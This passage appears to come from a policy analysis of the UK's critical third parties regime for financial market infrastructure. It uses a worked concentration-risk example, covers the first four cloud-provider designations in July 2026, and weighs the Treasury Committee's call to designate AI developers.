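The case for the regime depends mostly on the claim that no single firm can manage the risk. If an FMI could manage it by choosing its suppliers carefully, ordinary outsourcing rules would be enough. Mills did not explain why an FMI can't do this, but a simple calculation supports her claim.

### Ten firms and one provider

Suppose ten payment firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing service from their technology provider (the figures are invented). If they use ten different providers, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten firms lose service in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If they all use one provider, the chance is 1%. The expected number of firms losing service is 0.1 a year in both cases.

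The last column of the table adds a shared provider that is five times as reliable.

| | Ten separate providers, 1% each | One shared provider, 1% | One shared provider, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms losing service per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance that at least one firm loses service | 9.6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that all ten do | 10^-20 | 1% | 0.2% |

If ten firms each use a separate provider, one of the firms has an outage about once a decade, and most of its customers can probably pay through one of the other nine. Outages are rarer if the firms share a provider, but each one stops all ten firms at once, so customers can't switch to another.

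The example of the more reliable provider shows how Mills's first two premises can both be true. Each firm gains by moving to that provider, because the firm's own risk falls from 1% to 0.2%. But a simultaneous failure at all ten firms, which used to be practically impossible, now happens about once in 500 years.

A single firm can't easily see the risk that many firms will fail together. Its own chance of an outage is 1% whether or not the other nine use the same provider, and it may not know which provider they use. Leaving the provider would do little to solve the problem, because the other nine would still fail together.

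The figure of 10^-20 greatly overstates the safety of using separate providers. Real providers share power grids, telecoms networks and software, so their failures aren't independent. In its April 2025 paper on AI, published by the Bank of England, the FPC noted that the CrowdStrike update had triggered temporary outages of important banking and payment services. Two banks with different cloud companies could still have had outages at the same time if both used CrowdStrike's software.

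The arithmetic also supports Mills's insistence that FMIs stay responsible for themselves. Suppose each of the ten firms has its own fallback, with a 90% chance of keeping the firm running when the shared provider fails. On average, only one firm then stops when the provider fails, and the chance of all ten stopping in a given year falls from 1% to one in a trillion. But this depends on the fallbacks being independent. If all ten firms plan to switch to the same second cloud company, it may not have enough capacity to take them all at once.

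Many firms depend on the same FMI, so a clearing house that loses its cloud service stops clearing even for banks that have never been customers of the cloud provider.

### How the regime works

Parliament created the critical third parties regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, two years after the FPC recommended further measures. The Treasury designates companies as critical third parties (CTPs) under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

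The UK government's announcement of the first designations, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, says the main criterion is whether disruption at the provider could pose a risk to UK financial stability or to confidence in the financial system. A small company could therefore qualify if every clearing house depended on it, and a very large one might not if financial firms could easily do without it. The Treasury consults the provider and the three regulators (the Bank, the PRA and the FCA) before deciding, and the law sets no limit on the number of CTPs.

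The rules that the regulators published in November 2024 apply to a company as soon as the Treasury designates it a critical third party (CTP). According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), a CTP must identify and manage the risks to its critical services, and communicate promptly with the regulators and its financial customers, especially during a major incident. It must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms.

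The regulators can demand information from a CTP, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules specific to CTPs. Their powers cover only the systemic services that a CTP provides to the financial sector, not services such as Google's search engine or Amazon's parcel deliveries. Some CTPs also face similar rules in the EU, and the UK regulators have signed an agreement to share information about these CTPs.

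In the ten-firm example, the regime aims to reduce the 1% and to limit the damage if the provider still fails. It does not move any firm to a different provider. It could increase concentration if firms treated designation as a seal of approval and switched to the designated companies. The FCA tried to prevent this by stressing that designation is not authorisation, and that firms must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning.

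Regulators can only oversee the right providers if they know which ones firms share. Each FMI has to map its own suppliers but can't see anyone else's map. In February 2025 Mills said the Bank had proposed rules on reporting both outsourcing arrangements and operational incidents. The two kinds of report help to find concentration in different ways.

Outsourcing reports let the regulator compare firms' lists of suppliers. Suppose six firms buy fraud screening from four companies, all of which run on the same cloud. None of the six could discover this shared dependence alone, but the regulator could if the reports also listed the suppliers' own suppliers.

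From March 2027, FMIs will have to report incidents, and these reports can reveal a dependency that nobody had listed. If five firms report failures that began at the same time, they probably share a dependency. But the regulator learns about it only after the failure.

### The first four CTPs

The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
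- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

Mills told the FMIs in February 2025 that the Bank had launched the regime, but the regime covered no companies for another 17 months.

The UK government described all four companies as cloud service providers and did not mention AI in its announcement. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but none of the four is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The regime's first round therefore applies to a specialist developer's model only indirectly, through the cloud company that hosts it.

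Indirect coverage helps with some failures more than others. Suppose the payment operator's fraud model, from the earlier example, comes from a specialist developer and runs on a designated cloud. If the cloud company's data centre fails, the regulators can question the company directly and require improvements. If the developer releases a faulty update, the model may block honest payments even while the cloud works normally. The regulators would then have to act through the payment operator, which may have little influence over a developer many times its size.

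The first four companies designated do not include CrowdStrike either, though Mills used the outage it caused to show why outside suppliers matter.

### Whether AI developers belong on the list

Mills has not addressed this question in her speeches. In April 2024 she named cloud computing and data analytics as services on which firms depend, but not AI models. In Amsterdam in October 2025 she discussed concentration risk in programmable ecosystems, the ledger-based platforms on which firms can automate transactions. She warned that these could make firms dependent on particular technologies or platforms unless designers planned from the start for different systems to work together. The same worry applies fairly naturally to AI models, though she did not extend it to them.

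In its April 2025 paper on AI, the FPC said that financial firms mostly buy the most powerful models from outside, because building one takes more capital than a single firm could justify. Even a firm that builds its own may need a cloud company to run the model and outside suppliers for the training data. The FPC thought the market could become more concentrated over time, because generative AI is costly and complex and some companies tend to own several layers of the supply chain. But it also noted that open-source models are widely available, which could make the market less concentrated.

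The FPC was most concerned about cases in which firms cannot quickly switch providers. It said that suppliers of data and AI models could become CTPs, but that AI might be harder to oversee than other services, partly because regulators may struggle to identify niche providers.

The FPC drew on the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), in which the top three providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that respondents named, 44% of the AI model providers and 33% of the data providers. On these figures, cloud was the sensible place for the Treasury to start.

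Wraight (2026) reports, in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, that the 2026 edition of the survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems. This suggests that firms' reliance on outside AI is now considerable, but it doesn't show how many different providers they use or whether they could manage without them.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures are global, not specific to the UK. They add up to 168%, so many firms use at least two developers. That is mildly reassuring, but a bank that uses one model to write code and another to answer customers doesn't necessarily have a back-up for either. The survey also found that the top three cloud providers served more than 80%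 of firms, so two rival models may well run in the same data centre.

The AI Consortium is a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, its workshop on concentration found that firms may know little about a model's design or when it will change, and that vendors often make updates at short notice. A shortage of computing capacity and expertise outside a few companies could also limit firms' ability to respond if a popular service failed. The same problem arises when ten firms all move to one second provider, and it could be worse for AI because advanced models need so much specialised hardware.

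By June the workshop had surveyed its members' professional contacts. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month record the workshop's view that concentration comes from the nature of AI supply, particularly models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. The survey also pointed to greater reliance on AI accessed as an online service. Members heard that this can deepen dependence and make a supplier harder to replace than a model the firm hosts itself.

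A survey of contacts is weak evidence about the size of the problem, and the minutes give no figures from it. The views are the members' own, not Bank or FCA policy, and one member works for Amazon Web Services, which is now a CTP. But the finding is consistent with the FPC's analysis, and the consortium planned to publish a full report later in the year.

Another of its workshops distinguished fast contagion from slow. A provider's outage could disrupt many firms within minutes, and everybody would see it. Errors shared by many firms' models could spread gradually and might become visible only when somebody compared the firms. Both kinds strengthen Mills's claim that one firm cannot manage the risk alone. The slow kind could also escape the CTP regime until somebody notices it.

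The FPC went further in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to a summary by UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, the report counted frontier AI developers among the shared dependencies that could disrupt many firms at once. One danger was a precautionary shutdown of a shared service. If a developer switched off its model after finding a serious flaw, firms would lose it as they would in an outage. UK Finance added that the Bank expects resilience from other important technology providers as well as CTPs. In November the FPC repeated, in a Bank of England report, that AI was deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

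The case for designating an AI developer depends on how many vital services would stop without it. Wide use alone does not meet the criterion. Bank staff who lose a drafting assistant for a day can write their own emails, but payment operators that lose the model that screens for fraud may have to hold up payments or let some fraud through. The number of vital services that depend on AI in this way is changing. On 1 April 2026, Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly.

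### The Treasury Committee's complaint

Breeden was replying to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. According to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*, the committee concluded that regulators were doing too little about the risks, at a time when over 75% of UK financial firms used AI. The committee recommended AI-specific stress tests and practical guidance from the FCA. It also said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers as CTPs by the end of 2026.

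The committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers at its disposal". It wanted the FPC to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make formal recommendations to the Treasury.

Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label. She listed the Bank's work on AI since 2022, including principles for how banks manage models, the FPC's analysis, regular surveys and the AI Consortium. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports had also published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. On stress tests, she said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing. She said Treasury officials were gathering evidence on designation, and that an AI provider could become a CTP if its failure would threaten financial stability.

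Later that month, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but was still "perplexed at the apparent inertia" over the CTP powers, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury had not committed to bringing the major AI and cloud companies under the regime by the end of the year.

The Treasury responded in July by designating the four cloud providers. Economic Secretary Rachel Blake told the committee in a letter on the day of the announcement that more designations would follow as part of a rolling programme, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

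The committee was right about the delay. The rules had been in force for 18 months before they applied to anyone, and the FPC had asked for action in 2021. The committee's "wait and see" charge against the Bank is harder to defend, because the Bank had done a lot of work and the Treasury decides which providers to designate. Still, most of what Breeden listed was research, guidance and discussion, which does not bind AI developers.

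The July designations met the cloud part of the committee's recommendation more than five months early, but left out the specialist AI developers. There is a reasonable case for waiting until regulators know which vital services depend on which models, but regulators are only now receiving the reports that should help them find out. The first designations took years. If AI developers become critical as quickly as Breeden thought possible, the Treasury will have to designate them much faster.
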